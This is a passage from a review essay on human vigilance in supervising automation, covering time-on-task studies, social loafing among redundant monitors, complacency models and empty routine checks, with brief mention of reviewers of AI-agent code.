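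The exact timing of the decline is uncertain. Each 15-minute block contained only seven to nine images of each kind, and the two groups tended to do badly in the same blocks. On the diamonds, for example, both groups did worse in the second block, better in the third and worse again in the fourth. Tiredness doesn't come and go like that, so some blocks may have had harder images.

### When people attend less but perform well

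In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) doubled the session length again, to four hours. Participants watched over a group of unmanned vehicles and had to provide input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News, each person had four aerial vehicles and marked out areas for them to search.

As the hours passed, people became less able to keep their attention on the task, and they spent almost half the time distracted. Yet their reaction times to events the system generated generally became shorter. The best performer paid full or divided attention to the task for most of the session. The second best was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1% lower. He turned back to the task periodically and paid just enough attention to step in when the automation required his input.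 Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

Cummings and her colleagues concluded that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. Their experiment is good evidence that continuous attention is unnecessary when the system needs help only occasionally, but it is less informative about automation failures. Operators can react to an event that the system generates, and practice can make them faster, but a system that fails without registering the failure generates no event, so a distracted operator will discover the problem only by looking. The second-best performer's success also depended on looking back often enough for that task, and the same habit could be disastrous with a fault that becomes dangerous within seconds.

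Two experiments on brain activity and eye movements also found steady performance alongside signs of falling alertness. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022), 18 people supervised a simulated aircraft as it flew around obstacles. Each time the aircraft announced a left or right turn, the person judged whether the choice was correct. The two sessions took place on different days and lasted about 75 minutes each, and 60 of the 150 choices in each session were wrong.

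People judged 97.6% of the aircraft's choices correctly, and did as well at the end of a session as at the start. But their average sleepiness rose from 3.7 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale, and they became more bored. Scalp electrodes also measured theta power, the strength of brain waves at 4 to 8 cycles per second, which researchers associate with noticing errors and controlling attention. When the aircraft chose wrongly, theta power was lower at the end of the experiment than at the beginning.

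The lower theta power could mean that people were monitoring less closely or taking in less information. But the researchers analysed only the choices people judged correctly, so the change occurred even when people recognised the error. Somon and her colleagues also say that people may have got used to a system that was wrong 40% of the time and needed less effort to judge it. The drop in theta power therefore doesn't show whether people became less vigilant or more skilled.

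The experiment also made it very hard to miss anything. The simulation froze after each announcement until people answered, and they had a break after every 25 trials. Under these conditions, people who feel sleepy and bored can still recognise a wrong decision when something makes them look at it. This agrees with the evidence that time on task has little effect on sensitivity. But most automation does not stop and wait for its supervisor, and the experiment does not show how many errors the same people would have noticed without the pause.

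In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), twelve people monitored a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes, with one short break. The altitude, speed, heading and flap readings wavered constantly. Every 8 to 92 seconds, one reading made a larger change that lasted three seconds. The autopilot had made an error if this change went in a different direction from the previous large change. People therefore had to notice each of the 154 large changes and remember the one before.

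About 90% of participants' answers were correct, and this did not credibly change over the session. Their responses became very slightly faster, if they changed at all. But as time went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and their gaze rested on each point for a shorter time, which suggests that they were less alert.

But the researchers removed the trials on which people gave no answer, about one in ten. In a real monitoring job, those would be the missed events. The steady accuracy shows that people kept judging changes correctly when they responded, but it doesn't show that they kept noticing as many. The break may also have restored some vigilance, as Ficarella and her co-authors point out. They consider fatigue and boredom unlikely explanations for the eye movements, because either should have slowed people's responses. But people were also getting practice at an unfamiliar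 task, which could have hidden the slowing.

The experiment did find that people reacted more slowly after a long wait, regardless of how far into the session it came. An operator who has just come on duty may therefore also react slowly if nothing has happened for a while. People took roughly a quarter of a second longer to react after the longest wait than after the shortest. Before the later changes, they also moved their eyes less and looked at each point for longer. A quarter of a second would rarely matter in a control room, but the longest wait was only a minute and a half, and nobody knows how the delay grows when a system runs for hours without intervention.

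## Does cross-checking rise or fall as a session goes on?

When researchers counted cross-checks in the simulated chemical plant, some people made fewer as the session went on and others made slightly more. One might expect a decline, because the checks take time from the other tasks and rarely turn up an error, but the direction of the change seems to depend partly on whether people think somebody else is checking too.

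### Alone or with a partner

Cymek and colleagues had 36 people, all but one students, run the plant for about 48 minutes without a break. None of them knew the task beforehand, and they practised its three parts together for only six minutes. During the session 144 chambers appeared, which the researchers divided into 12 equal blocks of about four minutes for analysis. A chamber counted as fully cross-checked only if the operator had opened both readings. The researchers told everyone that the automation was fairly reliable but not perfect, but it never failed, because they wanted people to come to trust it as they would a real system with a very good record.

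Some participants worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same chambers at the same time. Safety experts often recommend redundant monitoring, in which two or more people check the same system, for places like aircraft and nuclear plants. The partners met before the session, and neither could start practising until the other had logged in. A partition then separated them, and they were not allowed to talk. They knew that only the team's result would count, so if either of them caught an error, the chamber would count as correctly checked for both.

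People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112.28 of the 144 chambers (78%), compared with 84.56 (59%) for people who believed they shared the task (p = .03). This is social loafing, putting less effort into a task when others share responsibility for it. The people who believed they shared the task recognised that they were not solely responsible, but did not report being significantly less motivated than those who worked alone.

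Over the 12 blocks, checks rose slightly among people who worked alone and fell slightly among people who shared the task (p = .002 for the difference between the two patterns). That p-value is probably a little too small, because the researchers don't seem to have corrected it for a common problem with repeated measurements, although they did correct their test of the overall change across blocks. The same correction would raise the p-value to just under .01, so the patterns probably did differ.

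The rise in checking among people who worked alone is the more surprising of the two changes, because 48 minutes of flawless automation should teach people that checks are unnecessary. The researchers had designed it with learned carelessness in mind. They suggest learning and routinisation as a possible reason for the rise. This is plausible because people had only six minutes of full practice beforehand, and anyone who gets quicker at ordering chemicals has more time left for the chambers. But the researchers did not report how well people did the ordering and cooling tasks. People could also have checked more because they had given up on the cooling vessels, in which case they would have been doing the job as a whole no better than before.

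The result also seems to conflict with Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, in which people with several tasks were less likely to catch a single failure late in a half-hour session than early on. Both findings could be right, because the studies measured different things. Molloy and Parasuraman recorded whether people noticed a failure, while Cymek and colleagues recorded whether people opened the readings, and someone can open more readings while taking in less of each. In the chemical plant, the arrival of each new chamber may also have reminded people to check.

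People who shared the task had the same practice, hours and flawless automation as people who worked alone, so tiredness and the automation's record can't by themselves explain why checks fell among those who shared it. Not everyone who shared the task necessarily checked less. If there were 18 people in each group, the published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 38 checks, so the average of 59% could come from a few people who had almost stopped checking and many who checked nearly everything.

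### The arithmetic of two monitors

The point of a second monitor is to catch what the first one misses, so the team's record matters more than either partner's. Suppose that each partner checks a share p of the chambers, and that one partner's choice of chambers has nothing to do with the other's. The chance that both skip a given chamber is (1 − p)², so the share that the team covers is:

1 − (1 − p)²

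If both people check at the solo rate of 78%, this comes to 95%, or about 137 of the 144 chambers. If both check at the 59% rate that Cymek and colleagues observed among people sharing the task, it comes to 83%, or about 119 chambers. The researchers also calculated what the teams actually achieved, counting a chamber if at least one partner had fully checked it.

| Who is checking | Share of chambers | Chambers out of 144 |
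|---|---|---|
| One person working alone (observed) | 78% | 112 |
| One person sharing the task (observed) | 59% | 85 |
| Two independent people at the solo rate (calculated) | 95% | 137 |
| Two independent people at the sharing rate (calculated) | 83% | 119 |
| Teams of two (observed) | 87% | 125 |

The teams covered about 13 more chambers than people who worked alone, half of the 25 that a second monitor should have added if neither had slackened. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .18), and in their abstract Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. Their data don't support so strong a claim. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from 6 chambers fewer than a single operator to 31 more, which includes both no benefit and the full benefit of 25.

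Even this range is probably too narrow. If half of the 36 people shared the task, they made up nine teams. Comparing nine teams with 18 individuals would leave 25 degrees of freedom for error (the number of independent scores minus the number of groups). The researchers report 34, which is what a comparison of 36 separate scores would give. A misprint is unlikely, because the corrected figures for their test of change across blocks also work out to 34. The researchers do not say how they entered the team scores, but they seem to have counted each one twice, once for each partner. If so, the team average looks more certain than it is. With nine teams and similar variation in both groups, the p-value would be closer to .3. The difference would still not be significant, but there would be even less reason to conclude that two people are no better than one.

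The teams did slightly better than the 119 that the formula gives for partners at the sharing rate, but with only nine teams, a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

Time on task made a clearer difference. In the first two blocks, the teams covered more chambers than people who worked alone. Then the people who worked alone began to check more, and the teams' lead almost disappeared in the remaining blocks, apart from the ninth. If these changes continued through a longer watch, a second monitor would be most useful at the beginning, even though people need more help later. Cymek and colleagues call for longer sessions to find out whether the decline in checking continues.

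### Missed failures and the prospect of feedback

This experiment had no failures for participants to miss, but earlier studies had also looked at errors. According to Cymek and colleagues, Skitka and her co-authors found in 2000 that two people made as many errors in monitoring system events as one person did. Skitka's team had not recorded how much each person monitored, so they couldn't tell whether social loafing was the reason.

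Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey and colleagues (2013) counted the checks. In both studies, people who believed they shared the monitoring cross-checked less than people who worked alone and were more likely to miss a failure. Neither group of researchers compared whole teams with single operators, whose scores were so close to the maximum that a team could hardly have beaten them.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek reported two experiments that measured both cross-checking and the detection of automation failures. People monitored either alone or with a partner. Some of those with partners knew that only the team's performance would count, while others expected feedback on their individual performance after the session. Those who didn't expect individual feedback made significantly fewer cross-checks than people who worked alone and found 25% fewer failures, and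 their teams did no better than one person. Those who expected it monitored about as well as people who worked alone, and their teams did better than one person.

The feedback was due only after the experiment, so it can't have taught anyone to monitor better during it. The prospect of being judged individually must have been enough to improve monitoring. This is good evidence that the people who loafed could have checked more than they did, and that tiredness wasn't the only reason they missed failures.

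A 25% loss cancels the advantage of a second person only if single operators are already very good. Suppose a single operator catches a share h of the failures and each partner in a team catches only 0.75h. If the partners miss failures independently, together they catch 1 − (1 − 0.75h)², which is more than h whenever h is below about 89%. If a single operator catches 60%, the team catches 70%. At 80%, the team catches 84%, a gain small enough for an experiment to miss. At 95%, the team does worse, catching 92%.

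Teams may do no better than one person because the single operators caught nearly everything, the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the gain was too small to detect. In a job where one monitor misses a third of all failures, a partner should still be worth having, even if both monitors loaf to this extent. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan in which every additional person makes the individuals about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, teams of two or three still do better than a single operator, but larger teams eventually do worse.

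### Checking after somebody else

Two people often check the same work one after the other. A nurse works out the dose of a drug and a colleague repeats the calculation, or a second radiologist reads a mammogram. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey studied this kind of double check in a simulated chemical plant, where participants did a quality-control task alongside two other tasks.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that neither partner loafed if the second checker couldn't see the first checker's verdicts. Second checkers who could see the verdicts of a very reliable partner put in much less effort than people who checked alone. According to *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), these second checkers checked less often over time, having seen that their partner made hardly any errors. They missed more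 of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

The second checkers did not put any more effort into the other task, for which they alone were responsible. So they weren't simply moving their effort to where it was needed, though a partner who had just done the work almost perfectly gave them good reason to. Teams still checked more chemicals and found more defects than single checkers did, whether or not the second checker saw the verdicts.

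People in the 2016 experiment loafed even though they knew nothing of their partner's results. It is unclear why people who couldn't see their partner's verdicts in 2022 didn't loaf as well. The partners in 2016 worked at the same time rather than in turn, which may have made each person's contribution seem less necessary, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

Cymek then removed the competing tasks in her 2024 experiments. People searched grey, noisy images made to resemble mammograms for the letter E, while ignoring the letter F. The images were slightly blurred, and people could sharpen a small area at a time by moving the mouse over it, so Cymek could record how long they searched and how much of each image they uncovered. There were 320 images, with only 36 targets among them, and a session took about an hour. A coloured frame around the images warned people when they were taking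 too long.

In the first of these experiments, second inspectors didn't see what their partner had marked. Sixty people worked alone or as first or second inspectors. All three groups got faster, from an average of 8.8 seconds per image in the first quarter of the session to 6.9 in the last, and they uncovered slightly less of each image. The number of targets they found did not change reliably. No group loafed, either. Two inspectors together found 71% of the targets, while a person working alone found 40%. Two independent partners who each find 40% should together find about 64%, so these teams did at least as well as expected.

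In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that they believed were their partner's but that Cymek had scripted. Every target was marked in the first three quarters of the session, but none of the nine targets in the last quarter were. Second inspectors' time per image stayed roughly constant, although Cymek had expected them to check less carefully as they learned how good their partner was. People who worked alone or inspected first got faster. Over the whole session, second inspectors averaged 7.0 seconds per image, first inspectors 8.9 and people working alone 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. Second inspectors seem to have started out quick and stayed that way, so a low level of checking doesn't have to develop gradually.

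When asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, second inspectors rated themselves 5.2 on a seven-point scale, and first inspectors rated themselves 6.1. Cymek takes this as a sign that the second inspectors eased off deliberately, but the difference just missed statistical significance, even in a one-sided test.

In the last quarter, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets, almost as many as the 3.21 found by people working alone. Cymek thinks these second inspectors may have done so much better than the second checkers in 2022 because they had no competing tasks. The sudden end of the marks may also have helped. The partner marked every target for 45 minutes and then marked none, which was an obvious failure, and the second inspectors uncovered slightly more of each image once the marks stopped. Inspectors would get no such warning from a partner who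 missed one target in a hundred.

Comparisons between the quarters are also hard to interpret because everyone saw the same images in the same order. A change in the number of targets found could mean that people had changed or that the later images were harder. Comparisons between groups don't have this problem, since all the groups searched the same images.

### What a count of checks leaves out

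A count of checks can show that an operator never opened the second reading, and so couldn't have noticed that it was wrong, but it can't show that an operator who did open the reading took it in.

Measures of checking can also diverge in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, reviews took far longer to complete, yet reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on the code and their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. These changes built up over many reviews rather than within one session. The researchers think the code spent longer in a queue and that reviewers spent less time inspecting it. The typical size of the proposed changes stayed the same, so easier work doesn't seem to explain the fewer comments and higher approval rate. But the agents' code may have improved,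 and neither comments nor approvals measure how many errors got through.

People who supervise AI agents describe something similar. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recalled asking an agent to implement something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. The study found no single behavior that consistently indicated effective or ineffective oversight. Some participants had relaxed without noticing, including one who realized it only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. These recollections can't establish how often people relax, but they give reason to doubt monitors' reports of their own care.

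The experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* shows most clearly how misleading a record of checking can be. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The 320 boards came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The session took about 90 minutes, with a break of at least a minute after each block. As in the mammogram task, the students had to uncover each blurred image bit by bit with the mouse.

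Some of the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm called Panda had inspected each board before them, and they saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. Before starting, both groups watched the arm move from board to board as if it were photographing each one, but the students who worked alone believed that it was inspecting different boards from theirs. The marks identified all 72 defects in the first three blocks, but left out five of the 24 in the last block.

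Both groups sped up greatly, from about 19 seconds per board in the first block to about 11 in the last two. They still uncovered nearly the whole board, with averages between 87.5% and 92% in every block, although the share fell slightly over time. The groups did not differ reliably in speed or in how much of the board they uncovered. Yet students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects that the robot missed, while students who worked after the robot found 3.3.

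The faster search was probably a sign of skill among people who worked alone. They found about 80% of all defects over the session and 85% of these five, so they don't appear to have missed many more by speeding up. The students who followed the robot sped up just as much and missed more. Nobody could have told from the times and the uncovered areas alone which group was doing better. The students' own reports wouldn't have helped either, because both groups said they had worked hard, felt responsible and done very well.

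The evidence for the difference in detection is modest. The researchers report p = .029, but their test statistic corresponds to about .067 in an ordinary two-sided test, so they seem to have used a one-sided test. That is defensible because they had predicted the direction, but each person had only five chances to miss a defect. Because all five came in the last block, the experiment can't show whether the students who followed the robot became less attentive as they learned how reliable it was or were less attentive from the first board. The researchers suspect that social loafing is stronger outside the laboratory, and Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* quotes Cymek on the need to test skilled workers in real workplaces.

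Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that the students kept up the routine of uncovering each board but gave less thought to what appeared. Manzey and colleagues had described something similar in 2012, in people who worked with an automated assistant. These people opened the information they needed to detect an error, but they missed the error and afterwards did not know what the information had been.

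The students may instead have seen the defects but required more evidence before marking them. After 72 defects, all correctly marked, an unmarked faint scratch is more likely to be harmless than the same scratch on a board that nobody has inspected. A stricter criterion should also reduce false alarms. The researchers did not report false alarms for the circuit boards, but in the mammogram task, second inspectors who saw their partner's marks averaged 0.42 false alarms over the whole session, compared with 1.58 for people who worked alone.

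## Why would practice increase checking in one case and reduce it in another?

Practice makes the whole job easier, which leaves more time for checks. But an operator who practises on a reliable system also learns that checks rarely find anything. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the operator had to learn at the start.

### What raises checking and what lowers it

Besides freeing time, practice makes each check easier. At first, the operator has to remember which readings are relevant to a diagnosis, find them on the screen and work out what they mean. With repetition, these steps merge into a routine.

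Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students look after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault set off the alarm, the student had to find its cause and order the right repair. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Most students had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault, and they could check the diagnosis by opening readings from tanks, flow meters and graphs.

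In the first of two experiments, 56 students worked through five 40-minute blocks. Fourteen worked without an aid throughout, and even they found the work less demanding after the first block. The others had the aid in the middle three blocks and opened fewer readings as those blocks went on. The readings they stopped opening were useful but not essential, and they still opened about 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The lower count therefore mostly reflects more efficient checking.

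These students had spent four and a half hours learning the system on an earlier day, so they could already check thoroughly and mainly had unnecessary checks left to cut. The people in the simulated chemical plant had practised the full job for only six minutes, and those who worked alone checked slightly more as they went on. This difference in training could explain why practice reduced checking in the first case and increased it in the second, although the tasks also differed.

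Trust reduces checking, and so does learned carelessness. Skipping a precaution saves effort every time, but is penalised only if something is wrong at that moment. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on a British railway line in 2015. Track workers had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were still running, and they assumed they could do the same after lunch, so a single success may have been enough to make them careless.

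Fatigue and boredom can reduce checking however well the automation has performed. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of mental fatigue that includes a reduced willingness to make an effort. On this view, a tired operator can still check but finds it harder to make the effort. The paper also distinguishes between fatigue caused by constant effort and passive fatigue, which develops during long, monotonous monitoring with too little to do. Passive fatigue is hard to tell from boredom.

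### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues propose that two feedback loops govern how much people check. In one, correct advice raises trust, and people who trust the aid put less effort into checking it. If nothing goes wrong, they take this as a reason to put in even less. The more reliable the aid, the longer this can continue. The other loop starts when the aid fails, which lowers trust and makes people check more. The researchers expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a success.

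They tested this in their second experiment, with 88 students. The aid diagnosed five faults in each 30-minute block and carried out the repair if the student confirmed its diagnosis. Half of the students worked for one block and half for four. At the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Half of the students in each condition had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had warned all the students to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it, according to *Misuse of automation*, their earlier report of the same experiment.

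Among students who worked for four blocks, those who had seen the aid fail at the start opened 97.4% of the necessary readings when its diagnoses were correct. Those who had not seen it fail opened 92.0%. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen it fail earlier followed it (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (5%). The reported p-value for this difference is below .03, but a chi-squared test slightly understates p with so few errors, and an exact test gives just under .05.

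The early failure lowered trust sharply, and Manzey and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to offset it. Checking did not fall as trust recovered. People may therefore keep checking carefully even as they regain confidence, and their trust ratings are a poor guide to how carefully they check.

The evidence for the loop that lowers checking is much weaker. Among students who had not seen a failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not change reliably. If good experience had steadily made them careless, more of them should have followed the wrong diagnosis after twenty correct ones than after five, but 3 of 22 did so after twenty and 6 of 22 after five. The researchers conclude that both loops determined how much people checked, but in this experiment only the effect of a failure is visible in the checks.

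Two hours and 20 faults may be too little for the loop to develop. There were also too few students to rule out a moderate effect. In the first experiment, 5 of the 14 students (36%) with the same kind of aid followed its first wrong diagnosis, which came after 18 correct ones. In the second experiment, 14% of the students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses followed the first wrong one. The difference could be due to chance or training.

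It is also unclear why an early failure helped. The students may have trusted the aid less, or learned to recognize when the readings contradict a diagnosis. In the second case, the failure gave them practice in rejecting bad advice, which an aid that is always right can't provide.

### When is a check worth making?

A simple model, which is the author's illustration rather than a finding, shows how these influences could combine. Suppose that a person checks whenever

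p > C / L

where p is the believed probability that the automation is wrong this time, C is the cost of a check and L is the cost of a missed failure. If a missed failure costs as much as 100 checks, C / L is 1%, and the person checks as long as they believe the automation is wrong more than one time in a hundred.

Suppose also that p starts at 5% and that, after n trials which the person has checked and found correct,

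p = 1 / (20 + n)

A person would believe this if they began with the equivalent of 20 earlier trials, one of them a failure. After 20 correct trials p has fallen to 2.5%, and after 80 it has fallen to 1%. At a cost ratio of 1%, checking stops being worthwhile after 80 trials. If practice makes checks easier and halves the ratio to 0.5%, checking remains worthwhile until trial 180. If fatigue makes checks harder and doubles the ratio to 2%, checking stops being worthwhile after 30 trials.

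In a session of 144 trials, the length used in the chemical plant, the practised person would check to the end, while the tired person would stop about a fifth of the way through. Both would have seen the same flawless automation and drawn the same conclusion from it.

The model also gives failures more weight than successes. If one of the n checked trials is a failure, p becomes 2 / (20 + n), and at a ratio of 1% the person should keep checking until trial 180 instead of trial 80, so it takes 100 more correct trials to make up for the failure. People who become much more careful after a single failure are therefore not necessarily overreacting.

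The first life-support experiment suggests that people check less thoroughly when a check takes more work. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 93.1% when they needed three or four. They completed 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and see how it reacted. Students whose aid carried out repairs by itself were the most likely to leave out these interventions.

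Time pressure may matter in the same way. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lorenz and co-authors in which one version of the aid waited a fixed time before acting so that the operator could veto its plan. With that version, operators had nothing to gain by confirming quickly, and they spent more time cross-checking. However, strong practice effects make this result hard to interpret.

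The model doesn't account for instructions, though people often check because someone has told them to. It predicts that a person will check everything and then suddenly stop checking, while real people check some cases and not others. It also assumes that a check always catches a failure. If a check catches only half of the failures, it is worth half as much, and at a ratio of 1% it stops being worthwhile after 30 trials.

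In the model, the person learns nothing from trials they don't check. Someone who stops checking after 80 trials keeps believing that the automation fails one time in a hundred, and won't find out if it gets worse unless a missed failure has consequences they can see. Real people probably count unchecked trials where nothing went wrong as further evidence that the system works. Learned carelessness differs from sensible learning in this respect, because such trials are only weak evidence that the automation worked correctly.

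### Is it complacent to check less?

Checking automation less can be the right decision when the automation is reliable and attention is limited. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed signal alone does not show that an operator was complacent. An operator who divides attention well among several tasks will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they say that calling such behaviour complacent blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

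To call someone complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how much that person should have checked. Manzey and colleagues drew on Moray and Inagaki's work to set one, working out which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis beyond doubt. This defines a complete check but doesn't establish that one was worth making. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and a wrong repair wastes the 60 seconds a repair takes. Someone whose sole aim was to save time should check only if they thought the aid was wrong more than one time in six. By that standard, most of the students checked too much, presumably because the researchers had told them to check or because they wanted to do the job well.

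*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* uses a different standard. It calculates how operators should divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. The paper applies the model to data from an earlier experiment and finds that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. The two models differ on whether reliability should affect monitoring, so a judgment of complacency depends on the assumptions behind it.

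The main reply to Moray and Inagaki's argument is that some failures would do enough harm to justify checking even very reliable automation. If a system fails once in 100,000 trials and missing a failure is a million times worse than making a check, the expected harm from skipping a check is ten times the burden of making it. The operator also can't learn from experience whether such a check is worthwhile. A run of 1,000 trials without a failure will happen about 90% of the time if the system fails once in 10,000 trials, and 99.9% of the time if it fails once in a million. The operator would probably see no failures in either case, although the expected harm is 100 times greater in the first.

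Wiederholt (2011) used an economic model to explain why people were so unprepared for events such as the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In the model, people can process only a limited amount of information, so they plan poorly for situations that are improbable and require an action unrelated to what they normally do. Supervising reliable automation fits this description, since the right action is nearly always to leave it alone. Under some conditions in the model, society would be better off if people thought more carefully about rare events than they choose to.

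Something similar could easily happen in a control room or a cockpit. The operator makes the effort of every check, while passengers or neighbours may suffer much of the harm from a missed failure. An operator who weighs only the effort and harm that fall on them may therefore check less than everyone else needs, even if they judge the probabilities correctly. This doesn't show that the operator is careless, and it partly supports Moray and Inagaki, because an employer who wants more checks than operators find worthwhile can make checking easier.

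### Opening the right data without taking it in

In the first life-support experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the readings needed to tell that it was wrong. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify.

The time students spent on each reading helps explain this. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted it, while those who missed it moved on as quickly as they had when the aid was right. The two groups had spent about the same time per reading while the aid was still right, so nobody could have identified the inattentive students from the speed of their earlier checks.

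Manzey and colleagues examined this more closely in their second experiment. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student had to say which readings they had opened and what these had shown. Of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, but he couldn't clearly explain why he had accepted it. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the readings they needed.

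The researchers call this looking but not seeing. Their evidence is good but not conclusive, because it rests on four people who answered after making up their minds. A student who has just accepted a diagnosis may misremember a reading as the one that fits it. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because viewing times in the first experiment did not change, and a student who had noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it.

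Routinisation is a plausible reason why checks become empty. To check, a person opens the data and compares it with what the automation reports. Opening the data involves the same movements every time, so it quickly becomes automatic. The comparison nearly always has the same result, and people can come to expect that result instead of working it out. Fisk and Schneider's participants practised detecting signals, but someone who checks a reliable system mostly practises confirming that all is well.

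A similar problem occurs with vigilance devices on trains, which require drivers to hold down a pedal or respond to periodic prompts to confirm that they are awake. According to Bosch and colleagues, earlier studies found that drivers' responses can become so automatic that they operate the device correctly even when they are much less alert and less aware of the situation. The device can therefore detect a driver's collapse but not whether the driver would notice a red signal.

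Bosch and colleagues tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator that regulated the train's speed by itself. They drove for 15 minutes, did a demanding memory task for an hour, and then drove for another 15 minutes. Their average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale, but they missed about as many reminders from the dead man's handle, a vigilance device (an average of 0.47 before the task and 0.43 after). They also sounded the horn sooner after seeing an orange cube beside the track, in 3.7 seconds instead of 4.5. The researchers think the drivers had probably got better at spotting the cubes, or had noticed their tiredness and made an extra effort.

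None of these changes was statistically significant, and the drivers missed so few reminders that there was little room for improvement. The hour of effort resembling mental arithmetic may also have produced a different kind of fatigue from an hour of watching a quiet track. The results therefore only weakly illustrate what the earlier studies found, though they are compatible with the idea that a habitual response can persist while a driver becomes sleepier.

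### How to tell the explanations apart

When an operator checks the automation less often, performance on the other tasks can help show whether the cause is trust or fatigue. An operator who has come to trust the automation can spend the saved time on those tasks, while a tired one should get worse at most things. After a rest, a tired operator should check more often again, but one who trusts the automation should have no new reason to doubt it.

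A researcher can recognise an empty check only if the automation fails and there is a record of whether the person slowed down on seeing the contradictory data. The predictions in the table are only tendencies. An operator may check more in the first half-hour because the work is becoming easier, then less as practice brings smaller gains and trust or fatigue continues to grow.

| Explanation | Number of checks | Speed of each check | Failures caught | Other tasks | After a rest |
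|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on the other tasks frees time | Rises | Little change | Rise with the number of checks | Improve | Gains remain |
| The check becomes easier but stays attentive | Holds or rises; inessential checks may fall | Faster, but slows when data conflict | Hold or rise | Hold or improve | Gains remain |
| The check becomes an empty routine | Holds | Fast, even when data conflict | Fall despite complete checks | Hold or improve | Little change if habit is the cause |
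| Trust and learned carelessness | Falls | Little change in the checks still made | Fall because of skipped checks | Hold or improve | Little change; a noticed failure restores checking |
| Fatigue | Falls | Slower or more variable | Fall, even among completed checks | Worsen | Recovers |
| Boredom | Falls or becomes irregular | More variable | Fall during lapses | Dull tasks worsen; engaging ones may not | Recovers, especially after a change of activity |

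## Do professionals get worse during a working session?

Most of the evidence on how professionals perform during a working session comes from studies of people trained to inspect images, such as X-rays of baggage or breasts. Their work resembles monitoring automation because they search many harmless cases for a rare one that matters. But they must give a verdict on every image, and it stays on the screen while they decide. Someone supervising an automated system may have nothing to decide for an hour, and a failure can begin and end in that time. Image inspectors therefore probably find it easier to stay attentive than many supervisors do.

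### The 20-minute rule and the planted threats

European regulation lets airport security screeners inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a stretch. They must then take a ten-minute break or change to another task, such as searching bags by hand. Nobody seems sure where the 20-minute limit came from. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, could trace it only to an airport security expert's belief that it rests on vigilance research. American screeners have worked for 30 minutes at a time, and Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, found the origin of that limit equally unclear. Vigilance research is a doubtful basis for either rule, because a screener who looks away at the wrong moment, unlike Mackworth's observers, can look back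 at the image.

Many airports test their screeners with software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of about 1–4% of real bags. The software notifies screeners when a threat they reported was planted and when they missed a planted one. It also records every response, so the airport can calculate a hit rate for screeners doing their ordinary work.

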